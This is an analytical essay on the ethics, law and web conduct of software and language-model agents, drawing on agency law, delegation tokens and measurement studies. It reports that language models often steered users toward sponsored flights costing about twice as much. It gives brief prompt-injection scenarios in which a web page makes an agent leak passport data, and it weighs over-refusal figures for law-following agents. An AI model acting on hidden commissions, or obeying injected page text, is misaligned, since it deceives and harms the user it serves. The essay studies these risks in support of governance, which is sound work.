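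The best defence comes from van den Hoven's *The use of normative theories in computer ethics*. He argues that there are several kinds of value, that no standard procedure resolves conflicts between them, and that ethical theories are useful mainly as sources of considerations. Step three would then help one notice things one might have missed, and the majority would be only a clumsy summary. Step three did draw attention to the default setting, which was the right thing to change. However, van den Hoven also expects moral judgements to be consistent, and the judgements here are not. The same default setting is a minor threat under one theory and an unjust means under another, and the off switch excuses a breach of the Golden Rule but does not restore the right to privacy.

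The presence of an off switch is also doubtful evidence of consent. *Do users change their settings?* (Spool, 2011) describes a survey of users' settings files from an early version of Microsoft Word. Of the several hundred people who sent in their files, fewer than 5 per cent had changed any of the 150 or so settings. Autosave was off by default, and the users Spool interviewed assumed that Microsoft had a reason for this. In fact, a programmer had filled the file with zeros until someone gave him the proper values, and nobody ever did. Programmers and designers, however, had often changed more than 40 per cent of the settings. The sample was informal, but it suggests that computer scientists should be careful about inferring consent from settings that ordinary users leave unchanged.

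In defence of Smith and colleagues, Clippy was much harder to overlook than an autosave setting, and the people it annoyed had a reason to look for the off switch. But they could not tell what Clippy monitored just by seeing it on the screen. The switch is better evidence that users could avoid the harm than that they agreed to it. The switch also protects only the user, since a shop cannot turn off John's agent.

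The paper first excludes the step of checking the law and later marks it "not applicable" to Clippy, which is a different claim and needs an argument. The omission is understandable in a short paper, since laws differ between countries, and two of the five took up the subject elsewhere. Van der Merwe, Pretorius and Barnard point out that South Africa's Electronic Communications and Transactions Act of 2002 lets companies choose whether to follow its rules on protecting personal data, although the constitution guarantees a right to privacy. Looking up the law might therefore not have settled whether Clippy's monitoring was acceptable. The law would matter more for an agent that can lose its owner's money, because somebody may then be liable.

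Smith and colleagues adapt the ethical theories by inserting "users, agents and hosts" into definitions that were about people. Taken literally, the new definitions give rights to life and liberty to agents such as Clippy and hosts such as a personal computer, and require utilitarians to consider their happiness. The paper gives no argument for this. There are arguments for giving artificial things moral standing. Van den Hoven notes that Kantian theories give it to all rational beings, including artificial ones, and that Luciano Floridi's "information ethics" gives it to information objects. But Clippy is hardly rational, and Floridi's theory seems to extend some respect to every computer file.

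A simpler reply is that "host" and "agent" stand for the people behind them. The host's right to property is the right of whoever owns the computer, and a mobile agent's right to privacy is its owner's interest in the data it carries. This reading makes sense of the questions without assuming that programs have interests. It also means Microsoft should have been among the stakeholders.

Lastly, Clippy is an odd choice of agent because it stays on one computer, often its user's own, and meets no other agents. Smith and colleagues define an agent partly by its lack of a fixed position, yet they say that Clippy obviously qualifies. This objection applies less to the Aglets in the conference version, which do travel. Clippy was also familiar enough for readers to check the reasoning against their own experience. But so little was at stake that almost any method would have led to a favourable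 verdict, so the case cannot show whether the framework would identify an agent that behaves badly.

Smith and colleagues also did not check whether two people who follow the steps separately would reach the same verdict. A recent dispute about language models suggests that the wording of such questions matters. *MoReBench* (2025) grades the models' moral reasoning on 1,000 scenarios, using more than 23,000 criteria written by human experts and annotators. It reported surprising shortcomings in leading models. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reanalysed the results and found that the low marks were partly due to the wording and coverage of the criteria. It recommends giving humans and models the same tasks and accepting more than one reasonable approach to a case.

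### An invented example: booking a flight

Suppose a travel website has an agent built on a language model. Maria asks it to book the cheapest convenient flight to Mumbai and gives it access to her card and email. The website has told the agent which airlines pay commission, but Maria does not know this. The agent books her a flight for $1,300 with one of those airlines, although another airline has a similar flight for $600.

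The security questions are more useful here than they were for Clippy. The agent needs Maria's card for one purchase, but not all her email. A hotel's page could contain a prompt injection that makes the agent send her passport details to a stranger or change her booking. The website may have a full log of what the agent did, but the log helps Maria only if she can see it.

The ethical steps also reveal the main fault, which is that the agent breaks its promise to look for the cheapest flight and violates Maria's right to know about the commission. Utilitarianism is less decisive because the extra $700 she pays is someone else's gain, so one also has to consider effects such as the loss of trust. Moor's test is clearer, because no impartial person would want a policy that lets advisers secretly take money for recommending worse deals. The TV test, which was "not applicable" to Clippy, gives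 the quickest answer here, since the arrangement depends on the agent keeping it secret. However, the analyst has to list the website and the airline as stakeholders, because the commission explains what the agent did.

This assumes that the analyst knows about the more expensive flight and the commission. An agent may also recommend the sponsor in one conversation and not in the next. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, gave 23 language models a similar task, and most recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the test 100 times on each of twelve models, mostly small or older ones. The models recommended the sponsored flight in 17 to 81 per cent of trials, averaging 47 per cent for the ten open-weight models. An analyst who tested a typical open-weight model only once would have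 a slightly better than even chance of seeing nothing wrong.

When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the average for those ten models fell from 46.9 to 1.0 per cent. A careful analyst might therefore do worse at judging an agent's honesty, because they would naturally ask for such a table and miss how the agent treats users who don't. Like Clippy's off switch, the request protects only the customers who know to use it.

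Subtler steering takes many controlled comparisons to detect. In *TourMart*, Liu (2026) offered simulated travellers the same trip twice, once after a message from a model that knew the commissions and once after a plain factual description. The sales message led to a net 11 extra acceptances in 143 pairs (7.7 percentage points) when one language model played the traveller, and to a difference of about 3 points over 270 pairs with another. Liu deliberately used borderline cases, and a fixed formula turned the models' impressions into decisions, so real customers may respond differently. Because no single extra booking need look suspicious, an analyst would have to run such a comparison first and include the result among the facts in step one to catch the steering.

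## What does an agent owe the person it acts for?

Maria's travel agent served two parties, and she knew about only one of them. In *Intelligent agents in an e-literate society*, Dowling (2003) observed that the word "agent" makes computer users think of a docile servant, although estate, literary and employment agents all have to balance competing interests. She thought some practices on the Internet fitted another model, the secret agent, who collects confidential information under a false identity. People trust human agents partly because they expect them to follow a code of ethics. Dowling wanted ethicists and programmers to write one for software, but she suggested little more than starting from Asimov's laws.

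The law of agency offers a more detailed model. It covers cases where one person, the principal, authorises another, the agent, to act for them, as a client does with a lawyer. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies it to language-model agents, with the user as principal, and draws mainly on the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard summary of American law. Under the *Restatement*, only people, organisations and other bodies with legal rights and obligations can be agents, so the law applies to software only by analogy.

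*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of such proposals, objects that they rely on the common law of English-speaking countries and leave out civil, religious and customary law. This gap is serious for anyone drafting an international rule, but it matters less to someone who wants a list of possible duties, since they can judge each duty on its merits.

### What the owner hands over

An owner who delegates a task to an agent gives it limited authority. The limits matter because an agent can usually do more with its powers than the owner intended. An agent given Maria's card number to buy one flight could also use it to buy a television.

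Instructions rarely make an agent's limits clear. Kolt discusses an owner who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months, starting with $100,000. The owner does not specify which website to use, which customers to approach or how to advertise. Under the *Restatement*, a human agent in this position must reasonably infer what the principal wants and sometimes go back and ask. Kolt considers a suggestion to train AI agents to be uncertain about their owners' goals, so that they ask more often.

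As a rough rule, an agent should ask when *pL* > *c*, where *p* is the chance that the owner would object, *L* is the loss from the mistake, and *c* is the value of the time the owner would spend answering. Suppose the agent has found a $590 ticket that Maria cannot return, and there is a 5 per cent chance that she would not want it. The expected loss is $29.50, so asking is worth a minute of her time. If there is a 2 per cent chance that she would pay $10 to avoid an aisle seat, the expected loss is 20 cents, and the agent should book the seat without asking.

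However, an agent that has misunderstood Maria will probably also underestimate *p*, so it will fail to ask when it should. Owners therefore need some rules that do not depend on the agent's judgement. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, describe a policy that lists what an agent may and may not do and requires human approval for everything else. They warn that too many requests lead to "prompt fatigue", where people approve whatever they are shown. A short list of permitted actions may therefore protect an owner less than a longer one, because it produces more requests.

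How often an agent consults its user need not depend on how capable it is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability and defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A designer could therefore make a highly capable agent wait for approval. The developers of AutoGPT, an early language-model agent, instead planned to require consent for fewer actions as the project progressed.

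Agents might also delegate work. Under the common law, a human agent can usually appoint a subagent only if they reasonably believe the principal consents, or in an emergency when they cannot reach the principal and must protect the principal's interests. Software agents can create helpers in seconds, and Kolt asks whether a helper should report only to the agent that created it or also to the human owner. Reporting to the owner as well seems safer, since an agent that has misunderstood its task will pass the misunderstanding on to its helper.

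### Loyalty, candour and competence

A human agent must obey lawful instructions, but this duty would not have protected Maria from a hidden commission, because she had given no instruction about commissions. The duty of loyalty covers such cases. As Kolt summarises it, an agent may not profit from transactions it makes for the principal, support the other side in them, compete with the principal, or use the principal's property or confidential information for itself or a third party.

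Read literally, the ban on profiting would not apply to what Maria's agent did, because the program kept nothing and the commission went to the travel website. The duty makes sense only if it also covers whoever operates the agent. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) identifies the system prompt, the instructions a company gives the model before the user types anything, as a source of conflict. The user normally cannot see these instructions. If any of them secretly work against the user, the user does not get the full benefit of the agent's work, which is itself a harm under agency law.

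If an agent is loyal, its owner also doesn't have to anticipate every way it might let them down. The language models that often recommended sponsored flights unless the customer first asked for a neutral table fell well short of this standard. A client's failure to ask for such a table would hardly excuse a human travel agent who took a secret commission.

Kolt suggests that regulators might presume an agent disloyal until it explains how its actions serve the user. This would shift the burden of proof from Maria to the company. But a language model can produce a plausible case for almost any flight, so its explanation would be little evidence of loyalty unless someone could check it against the prices and commissions.

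Human agents must make a reasonable effort to tell the principal facts that they know, or should know, the principal would want. Kolt points out that nobody can reliably find out what a language model "knows". Commissions are an easier case, because a company that puts them in the system prompt has a record of what it gave the model. A rule requiring companies to disclose these payments to customers would not need a theory of machine knowledge.

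*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) adds a duty of care. Kolt argues that with software, incompetence is often a bigger problem than self-interest. Agency law mostly addresses the risk that human agents will put themselves first, which firms try to prevent with bonuses and penalties. A customer-service agent that gets the company's refund policy wrong has no such motive, so a bonus will not improve it. Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who argues that programming an agent to care about its own money would create the conflict of interest that agency law is meant to prevent. Motives still matter, as the sponsored flights show, because the company that writes the program's instructions has them even if the program does not.

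An agent can act competently in its owner's interest and still leave the owner with too little control. Friedman and Nissenbaum (1997), in *Software Agents and User Autonomy*, proposed adding user autonomy to the usual criteria for judging agents, such as competence, reliability and trust. By autonomy they meant the ability to act on one's own decisions, for one's own reasons and goals. Software can undermine autonomy if it lacks a function the user needs, is too complicated, hides how it works or misleads people about what it does. For example, a mail filter might delete only junk for a year, but if its owner cannot see the rule it follows, she cannot tell whether the rule matches her wishes or update it when her wishes change.

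### How delegation credentials work

Maria could tell her agent in plain English to spend no more than $700, but it might ignore the limit because of a prompt injection or a misreading. South and colleagues want websites to be able to check the limit themselves. Their scheme extends OAuth 2.0, which lets someone give a calendar service permission to read their airline bookings, and OpenID Connect, which adds a way to confirm who the user is. An OpenID provider, such as Google, handles the login. The scheme uses three digital credentials, called tokens.

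| Token | Contents | Who issues or controls it |
|---|---|---|
| User's ID token | Information about the owner, as in an ordinary login | The OpenID provider issues and signs it |
| Agent-ID token | An identifier for the agent and, optionally, its capabilities and limitations | The owner controls the keys |
| Delegation token | What the agent may do, with any limits and an expiry time, and references to the other two tokens | The owner issues and signs it |

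Maria logs in to the provider and registers her agent, though the vendor could register it automatically. She then signs a delegation token that lets the agent book one flight on either of two websites, for up to $700, before Friday. This token can include hashes of the two other tokens, which identify Maria and her agent. A hash is a short code computed from a token's contents, and it no longer matches if anyone alters the token. This prevents another agent from using Maria's permission with a different identity.

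When the agent tries to book, the website checks the signatures, confirms with the provider that the tokens are valid, and compares the request with the limits. It can then determine that it is dealing with an AI agent, who owns the agent, and whether the owner has authorised this purchase. It would reject the $1,300 flight but accept a sponsored one at $690, even if the agent had seen a similar flight for $600, because a token, like a Telescript permit, cannot show that a permitted purchase is a good one.

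The description of the agent is less reliable than the rest. South and colleagues put the owner in charge of the agent-ID token's keys, but in their account of how two agents authenticate each other, the provider issues the token. A host would want to know which applies, because an owner who vouches for their own agent could exaggerate its abilities. In one of their examples, an agent that can only read text logs in to a medical portal with a doctor's credentials. The agent ignores a specialist's video, and the doctor misses the agent's standard warning that it had not used all the available information. An accurate token would have let the portal ask for a human review.

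Maria can end the agent's authority by letting the token expire or revoking it early. Revocation works only if the website checks for it. An agent could save time by presenting its token without the full login, but South and colleagues note that the website would then be less sure the token is still good. Short expiry times limit the damage. Neither expiry nor revocation can cancel a ticket the agent has already bought.

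Spending limits are harder to enforce when an agent makes several purchases at once. Suppose Maria's $700 is a limit on her total spending, and the agent sends a $600 booking to both websites at the same time. Each website checks that the price is under $700 and accepts, so she has spent $1,200. *Provable Authority* (2026) deals with this by reserving the money against the total before issuing a credential that works only once. The second request would then fail because only $100 would be left. Some payment companies have built related systems. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the user's authorisation is a signed "mandate" tied to the contents of a particular transaction, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets merchants authenticate agents.

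Limits on an agent are harder to write than to check. South and colleagues distinguish limits on resources, such as files and websites, from limits on tasks, such as "draft a financial report". Ordinary software can enforce a list of files, but it cannot easily decide whether an action is part of drafting a report. The researchers therefore rely mainly on resource limits and use a language model to translate the owner's wishes into them. If an owner writes that the agent may work on "projectAlpha" but not see financial folders, the model lists the relevant folders, blocks "financials2023", and shows the result to the owner for approval.

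This division of labour is sensible, but South and colleagues concede that owners may miss errors in the translation and that attackers could try to manipulate the model that produces it. They had not tested how accurate such translations are. The approach does protect owners when something goes wrong later. For example, an agent that falls for a prompt injection still cannot open a folder it has no access to.

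### Keeping the owner's secrets

An agent's credentials do much less to control what it discloses than what it can access. If Maria's agent can read her calendar to find a free evening, it can also tell a restaurant that she has a hospital appointment on Tuesday. Dowling cites a researcher who distinguished two threats to privacy: the user's own agent may disclose personal information, and other people's agents may try to extract it. Both threats apply to a language-model agent at once, because it must judge what to reveal while strangers try to influence that judgement.

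Kolt describes a proposed duty of confidentiality that would forbid an agent to disclose information against the user's interests. This would cover the most John would pay for a camera, whether or not bluffing about it is acceptable. But an agent must reveal some information to be useful. For example, an airline needs Maria's passport number, but a restaurant does not. South and colleagues use contextual integrity, the idea that the right flow of information depends on who is involved, what they share, under what conditions and in what setting. They suggest giving an assistant separate credentials for work and personal life, so that services can reject an attempt to fill in a personal form with information from work documents.

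The safest approach is to keep unnecessary information away from the agent. To arrange dinner, it only needs to know which evenings Maria is free, and a calendar service could supply just that. This protects her even if someone tricks the agent, because it cannot reveal an appointment it never saw. But owners often want an assistant because it knows a lot about them, and an agent that cannot see the hospital appointment cannot suggest a quieter evening afterwards.

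Confidentiality also has to bind the companies behind the agent, because they can gain a good deal from what it reads. Kolt mentions companies that use confidential information for personalised marketing or to train new models without the user having asked for either. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that people should generally be able to delegate their access to a website to an agent, partly because an AI agent, unlike a human friend, gains no private benefit from what it reads. That may be true of the program, but its vendor can still benefit. Pattison and colleagues partly accept this, since they say that an agent oversteps its authority if it collects training data for its model's provider.

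The delegation scheme itself creates a privacy risk, because the OpenID provider can see which services an agent visits and build a profile of its owner. South and colleagues suggest giving each service a different pseudonym for the agent, or using credentials that let the owner reveal only the necessary facts. They also suggest that AI vendors could act as OpenID providers. This would be convenient, but the company that runs Maria's agent would then also confirm her identity and see which services the agent visits. An owner who worries about the vendor's loyalty would do better with an independent provider.

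### When the owner asks for something unlawful

The duty to obey covers only lawful instructions, so a human agent does not owe a principal help with a crime. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) want designers to build the same limit into AI agents. They contrast a law-following agent, which refuses illegal actions even when its owner orders them, with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when that suits its owner.

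A henchman agent may weigh the expected penalty for breaking the law against its owner's gain. Suppose an owner could gain $10,000 by having an agent break into a competitor's computer. If the fine is $50,000 and the chance of being caught is 10 per cent, the expected penalty is $5,000, so such a henchman would go ahead. A fine of more than $100,000 would deter it, unless it found a way to make detection less likely. A law-following agent would refuse regardless of the fine or the chance of being caught.

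The argument for requiring agents to obey the law is strongest for governments. Officials who want to abuse their power have usually needed other people to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues fear that software without such scruples would make tyranny easier. Legal immunity often protects governments and their employees from lawsuits, so the threat of penalties may deter them very little. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025), O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan therefore want proof that agents will obey the law before anyone entrusts them with government power.

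O'Keefe and colleagues propose giving agents legal duties without giving them rights or making them legal persons. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, a critical evaluation, Hernandez Delgado (2025) looks to Spanish law for precedents for this unusual status. O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law, which covers wrongs such as negligence, rather than insisting that agents obey every law. They are unsure how far the requirement should extend beyond government and other high-stakes work. They would also consider letting an agent take some actions that might turn out to be illegal.

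The case for strict obedience begins with the owner's autonomy. A word processor can be used to type a threatening letter, and the law holds the writer responsible. On this view an agent is also a tool, and one that refuses orders replaces the owner's judgement with the vendor's. *AI Agents and the Law* similarly criticises developers who impose their own definition of harmlessness and so deprive users of some benefit, although it too makes an exception for illegal actions.

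Agents will also misjudge the law. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 1,000 is seriously illegal, and that an agent refuses 95 per cent of those and wrongly refuses 1 per cent of the others. Out of 100,000 requests, it would correctly refuse 95 and wrongly refuse 999, so most of its refusals would be mistakes.

Defenders of law-following agents can reply that wrongly refusing a request is often less harmful than wrongly carrying it out. Someone whose agent wrongly refuses can often do the task in person or ask a lawyer, whereas the victim of a break-in may never recover the data. Agents would also make fewer wrong refusals if they refused only a short list of serious offences rather than everything illegal. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that laws passed by a democracy have more legitimacy than values chosen by a company. This is a good answer to the complaint about harmlessness,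 but it gives no reason to make agents enforce the laws of a dictatorship, where a disobedient agent may be better.

The comparison with a word processor is limited, because a word processor leaves every step to its user, while an agent may choose an illegal step that its owner never thought of. An agent asked for a competitor's prices might break into the competitor's computer, which its owner did not necessarily want. In such cases a law-following agent serves its owner better than an obedient one, because it keeps them out of trouble they did not choose. The two sides disagree only about owners who knowingly ask for something illegal. Whether an agent should refuse a private owner depends largely on whether penalties work, and for minor offences they may be enough. Governments with immunity do not face those penalties, and if agents take over from officials who could refuse illegal orders,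 it is hard to see what other than the agent's own refusal would replace that check.

Neither position helps much with requests that are lawful but harmful. Suppose Maria tells her agent to reserve tables at eight restaurants for Friday so that she can choose at the last minute. This may well be legal, but seven restaurants will have empty tables. Weld and Etzioni ranked safety above the owner's orders, but that ranking would apply here only if someone had listed an empty table as a harm. Friedman and Nissenbaum accepted that designers may sometimes have good reasons to limit a user's autonomy. If the agent refuses, it still owes Maria honesty. It should tell her that it will book only one table, so that she can telephone the other seven restaurants herself, because pretending they were full would take the decision away from her.

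## How should an agent behave on a host it visits?

Even to book one table, Maria's agent uses a computer that belongs to someone else. The restaurant can reasonably expect the agent to identify itself, use no more than a fair share of the website's capacity, and keep to the site's limits. Telescript hosts could force a visiting agent to do all of this, but on today's web most of it is up to the vendor.

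In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) measured how vendors use this freedom. They studied AI search agents, which fetch web pages to answer a question but do not buy or book anything. Between September and November 2026 they ran two websites, one served directly and one served through Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects other companies' websites. They put questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, maker of the chatbot Grok.

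Each question gave the address of a test page and asked for a code hidden at a certain place in the text. Nobody could guess the codes, so a correct answer showed that the model had received that part of the page. The address also contained a tag for the service, which let the researchers recognise its requests in their logs even if the program that sent them was disguised. To find out whether a service kept pages, they then asked about a different code on the same page. A correct answer without a new request meant that the service had kept the page. They ran most tests at least three times and repeated some in consumer apps. They left Google out of most tests on their own sites because its page-reading tool gave inconsistent results.

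| Test | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name sent with each request | ChatGPT-User | Claude-User | An ordinary browser on a Mac |
| Requests per question (median) | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Addresses the requests came from | 235 | 47 | 7,774 |
| Read robots.txt | No | Yes | No request traced to it |
| "Unavailable, wait ten seconds" | 3–4 requests, without waiting | 1 request | 5–7 overlapping requests |
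| "Too many requests, wait" | 1 request | 1 request | 5–7 overlapping requests |
| Page not found | 1 request | 1 request | At least 4 overlapping requests |
| Endless redirect | Followed 1 | Followed 9 | 57–77 requests |
| Answered one customer from a page fetched for another | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Identifying itself

A program that requests a web page normally sends its name in a line called the User-Agent. OpenAI's and Anthropic's programs sent names that a website can look up. xAI's sent the names of Safari and Chrome, and its 8,286 requests came from 7,774 different addresses on roughly 1,260 networks. Chen and colleagues checked 100 of these requests by hand and found that 38 came from hosting companies, where one would expect a vendor's servers, and 62 came from internet and phone providers. A shop would therefore be unable to write a rule that allows or blocks Grok by name or address.

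Agents that operate a full browser are also hard to recognise. *FP-Agent* (2026) tested seven of them. Cloudflare's bot detection caught one, while the paper's own system caught all seven from the way they typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. Vendors could presumably make their agents move more like people, so this method may become less effective.

Web Bot Auth is an attempt to replace such guesswork with proof. Its current draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), comes from engineers at Cloudflare and Google. The vendor makes a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private one and publishes the public one on its own website. When the agent requests a page, it uses the private key to sign at least the name of the site it is visiting, the location of the public key, and the times when the signature was made and will expire. It sends the result in three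 extra headers, which are lines of information attached to a request:

- *Signature-Agent* gives the location of the public key.
- *Signature-Input* lists what the agent has signed, with the times and the key it used.
- *Signature* contains the signature itself.

The site fetches the vendor's public key, or uses a copy saved from an earlier visit, and checks that the signature matches. If it matches, someone who holds the vendor's private key signed the request.

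ChatGPT Work's cloud browser already signs its requests this way, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*. In August 2025 the programmer Simon Willison captured a signature from an earlier ChatGPT agent. It covered the specific page as well as the site, and it expired after an hour. The draft allows a signature to cover only the site's name, and it recommends a maximum lifetime of 24 hours. Anyone who copies such a signature can reuse it on any page of the site until it expires.

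The signature identifies the vendor's service, not the owner. Meunier and Major warn against giving individual people their own keys, because websites could use them for tracking. Sharing a signature with other users lets John compare prices without telling every shop who he is. But if one ChatGPT user misbehaves, the shop cannot use the signature to distinguish him from the others. The signature also does not show that John authorised a purchase. For that, the shop would need something like the delegation tokens that South and colleagues proposed.

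### Using a fair share

Telescript could measure a fair share exactly because, as Spellbound Productions describes, its permits set limits in seconds, bytes and "teleclicks" of computation. Permits also determined whether an agent could travel or create other agents, through entries that a university lecture slide, *Telescript agents*, lists under names such as *canGo* and *canCreate*. White says that an agent could read its permit but not increase it, and had to share its allowance with any agents it created. An agent with 90 teleclicks that created two helpers would still have only 90 for all three. In their patent, White, Helgeson and Steedman wrote that permits prevent "unauthorized or inadvertent" overuse, so they were also thinking of agents that were merely badly written.

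The nearest equivalent on the web is a rate limit. The site counts the requests from one address or one named program, and when there are too many it responds with the code 429, "too many requests". It can add a Retry-After header that gives the number of seconds to wait or a time to come back. A site that is overloaded or under repair can send the same header with the code 503, "service unavailable". The web's technical standards do not require a program to follow the header.

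Chen and colleagues report that no service acted on the Retry-After header, but only OpenAI's clearly disregarded it. It retried after a 503 response before the specified ten seconds had passed, though it did not retry after a 429. Anthropic's service never retried, so the wait did not apply. xAI's sent overlapping requests whether or not an earlier one had failed, so the researchers could not tell which were retries.

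Those overlapping requests are the clearest case of an agent taking more than it needs. xAI's program read only the first half megabyte of a long page but downloaded the whole page each time. At six requests per question, the host of a two-megabyte page sends about 12 megabytes for an answer based on half a megabyte. A limit per address would rarely stop this, because almost every request looks like a new visitor. Telescript's rule about sharing an allowance closed this gap. OpenAI's program wasted traffic on a smaller scale by downloading Markdown, XML, CSV and Word files that it then rejected as unsupported.

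An agent puts less load on a host if it keeps a page and reuses it. Koster asked robot authors in 1993 to share their results for much the same reason. In every trial the researchers completed, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI answered one customer's question from a page they had fetched for another. The consumer apps varied more. ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's app always shared pages between users, and Grok did so in two of three trials, while Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta AI fetched the page again for a different user.

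A vendor's agent can also send a host too few requests. Anthropic's program kept a record that a page had failed and did not request it again for as long as the researchers tested, up to about 11 hours. Its answers kept describing the page as broken even though it was working. A second request would have been much more considerate toward a shop whose site had been down for ten seconds.

### Keeping to the host's limits

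The oldest way to state limits is robots.txt. In *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, Koster (2022) and three co-authors turned his 1994 convention into a formal specification. A camera shop's file might look like this:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /reviews/
Allow: /reviews/cameras/

User-agent: ClaudeBot
Disallow: /
```

A crawler follows the group of rules under its own name or, if there is none, the group marked with an asterisk. If several rules match an address, the longest one applies. If none match, the crawler may read the page. Most crawlers may therefore read a page under */reviews/cameras/* but not one under */reviews/lenses/*. ClaudeBot, which gathers training data for Anthropic, has its own group of rules, which bars it from the whole site. If the server fails when a crawler asks for the file, the crawler must treat the whole site as off limits.

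Compliance is still voluntary, and Koster and his co-authors warn that listing a secret page in the file tells everyone where it is.

In the tests by Chen and colleagues, Anthropic's program had read robots.txt within the hour before 99.9 per cent of its page requests. OpenAI's program never requested the file. The researchers traced no such request to xAI, but they could not put their tag in the file's address, so they might have missed one from a program that looks like a browser. Of the ten consumer apps, one clearly read the file before the page, five did not, and four gave no clear result. Both test sites allowed every crawler everywhere, so the tests could show whether a program read the rules but not whether it would obey a restriction. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT-User reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the European sites that had listed it by name.

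A site can also use the Cache-Control header to limit how long others may reuse a copy of a page they have fetched. The setting *no-store* forbids keeping a copy, and *private* forbids keeping one in a store shared by several people. Chen and colleagues tested 19 settings and found that OpenAI reused every page for about half an hour and xAI reused every page throughout the 80-minute test, whatever the header. Anthropic also reused every page until mid-October, when it began to fetch *no-store* pages afresh for every question, but it still reused pages marked *private*. On public websites that set a limit on reuse, 76 per cent of Anthropic's answers came from a copy older than the site allowed.

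Suppose the second shop on John's list cuts its price at noon. In the tests, OpenAI began to give updated answers after about 30 minutes, but about 60 per cent of its answers still quoted the old version even when it had just fetched the new one. Anthropic and xAI could keep giving the old version for a day or more. John might therefore miss the cheapest shop, and the shop would not find out, because an answer from a stored copy is not recorded in its log.

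Neither robots.txt nor Cache-Control covers what an agent does on a page, such as pressing a button. Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, propose a file called *agent-permissions.json* for this purpose. A restaurant could include the following rule:

```
{
  "verb": "click_element",
  "selector": "#reserve-table",
  "allowed": true,
  "modifiers": {
    "human_in_the_loop": true,
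    "rate_limit": { "max_requests": 2, "window_seconds": 3600 }
  }
}
```

The CSS selector identifies the reservation button. An agent may press the button at most twice an hour, and only after a human has confirmed. The software that operates the agent's browser can check this before each click and block a third click within the hour. The check is ordinary code, so it works even when the language model misreads the page or follows a prompt injection.

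The file can also hold guidelines in everyday language, such as a ban on sending direct messages to other users, and it can point agents to a programming interface to use instead of the web page. The model has to interpret the guidelines, so it may not follow them. A dishonest site could also use the guidelines for prompt injection, and Marro and colleagues advise developers to treat the file as untrusted text.

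The rule above would not stop Maria's agent from holding tables at eight restaurants, since each restaurant would receive only one click. A guideline could forbid this, but no one else could tell whether the agent was complying. Marro and colleagues expect their file to suit shops and booking sites better than sites that depend on advertising, which can lose money even when an agent behaves politely.

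### Does robots.txt apply when a person asked for the page?

Vendors disagree about whether robots.txt applies to agents that fetch pages for a user. OpenAI tells site owners that they can use the file to manage its search and training crawlers, but that the rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because a user initiates its visits. Its documentation used to apply the file to all three programs, as PPC Land reported in *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, shares OpenAI's current view. Anthropic promises that its crawlers and fetchers will follow the file, including Claude-User, which fetches pages in response to users' questions. It has a separate policy for the browsers it hosts.

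The wording of the specification favours OpenAI. It defines crawlers as automated clients, gives the example of search engines that follow links, and does not mention fetches that a user triggers. John's browser does not check robots.txt either, and it seems odd that he may read a page himself but may not send a program to read it for him. Pattison and colleagues argue for delegated access on similar grounds. Some people also need the help, and Marro and colleagues count accessibility tools among the useful programs harmed when sites block all agents.

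On the other side, Chen and colleagues point out that a browser shows the page to a person, whereas an agent hands it to software. This matters to sites that depend on visitors. They cite a Pew Research Center study in which Google users clicked a link inside an AI summary only 1 per cent of the time. The agent also often decides what to read, and other research they cite found that one question can trigger 10 to 40 fetches. The agent is then choosing pages much as a crawler does, even though a person asked the question.

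OpenAI's argument is strongest when John gives the agent an address and only he sees the result. It is much weaker when the agent picks 40 pages and the vendor keeps them to answer other customers. OpenAI's exemption covers both cases, and so does Anthropic's promise, which means Anthropic's agent has to skip a page that John could open himself.

The questions in the measurement study always named the page, so OpenAI's program ignored robots.txt in the situation where doing so is easiest to defend, and in line with published policy. But the argument from wording fails when a site lists ChatGPT-User by name, because the site's owner clearly means fetches made for users. OpenAI would then have to argue that the owner has no right to refuse them, which is a question about access rather than the meaning of robots.txt.

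### Why polite agents lose out

Following the rules limits what an agent can do for its user. According to Search Engine Journal, 26 per cent of websites in North America and 9 per cent in Europe disallow Claude-User. If John's agent obeys robots.txt and a quarter of 20 American camera shops exclude it, it can compare only 15 prices. A rival that ignores the file can compare all 20, and John will notice only that the rival is more thorough.

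The rival also runs little risk if it hides. A site can block a program that calls itself ChatGPT-User with one line in its firewall, but it cannot easily block a program that looks like Safari on a home connection without shutting out customers as well. A site needs to identify an agent to penalise it, so its penalties fall mainly on agents that were honest about at least their identity.

Search engines followed robots.txt for years although nobody forced them to. Marro and colleagues attribute this to largely shared interests, since search engines needed pages to index and most sites wanted people to find them. Web scrapers, which want as much data as possible whatever the site prefers, often ignored the file. An AI agent that reads a page and sends few visitors back gives a site less reason to admit it, which leaves the agent's vendor with less to gain from asking permission.

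Signatures solve part of this problem. The crawlers that falsely used Google's name in Sun and colleagues' log could not have produced a signature that matched Google's key. Signatures also let a site recognise an agent it has dealt with before and set one limit for everything a vendor signs, however many addresses the requests come from. This would restore something like Telescript's shared allowance. A stolen key would still be usable for a while, because the draft has no way to revoke one. The vendor can only remove the key from its website and wait for other sites to refresh their copies.

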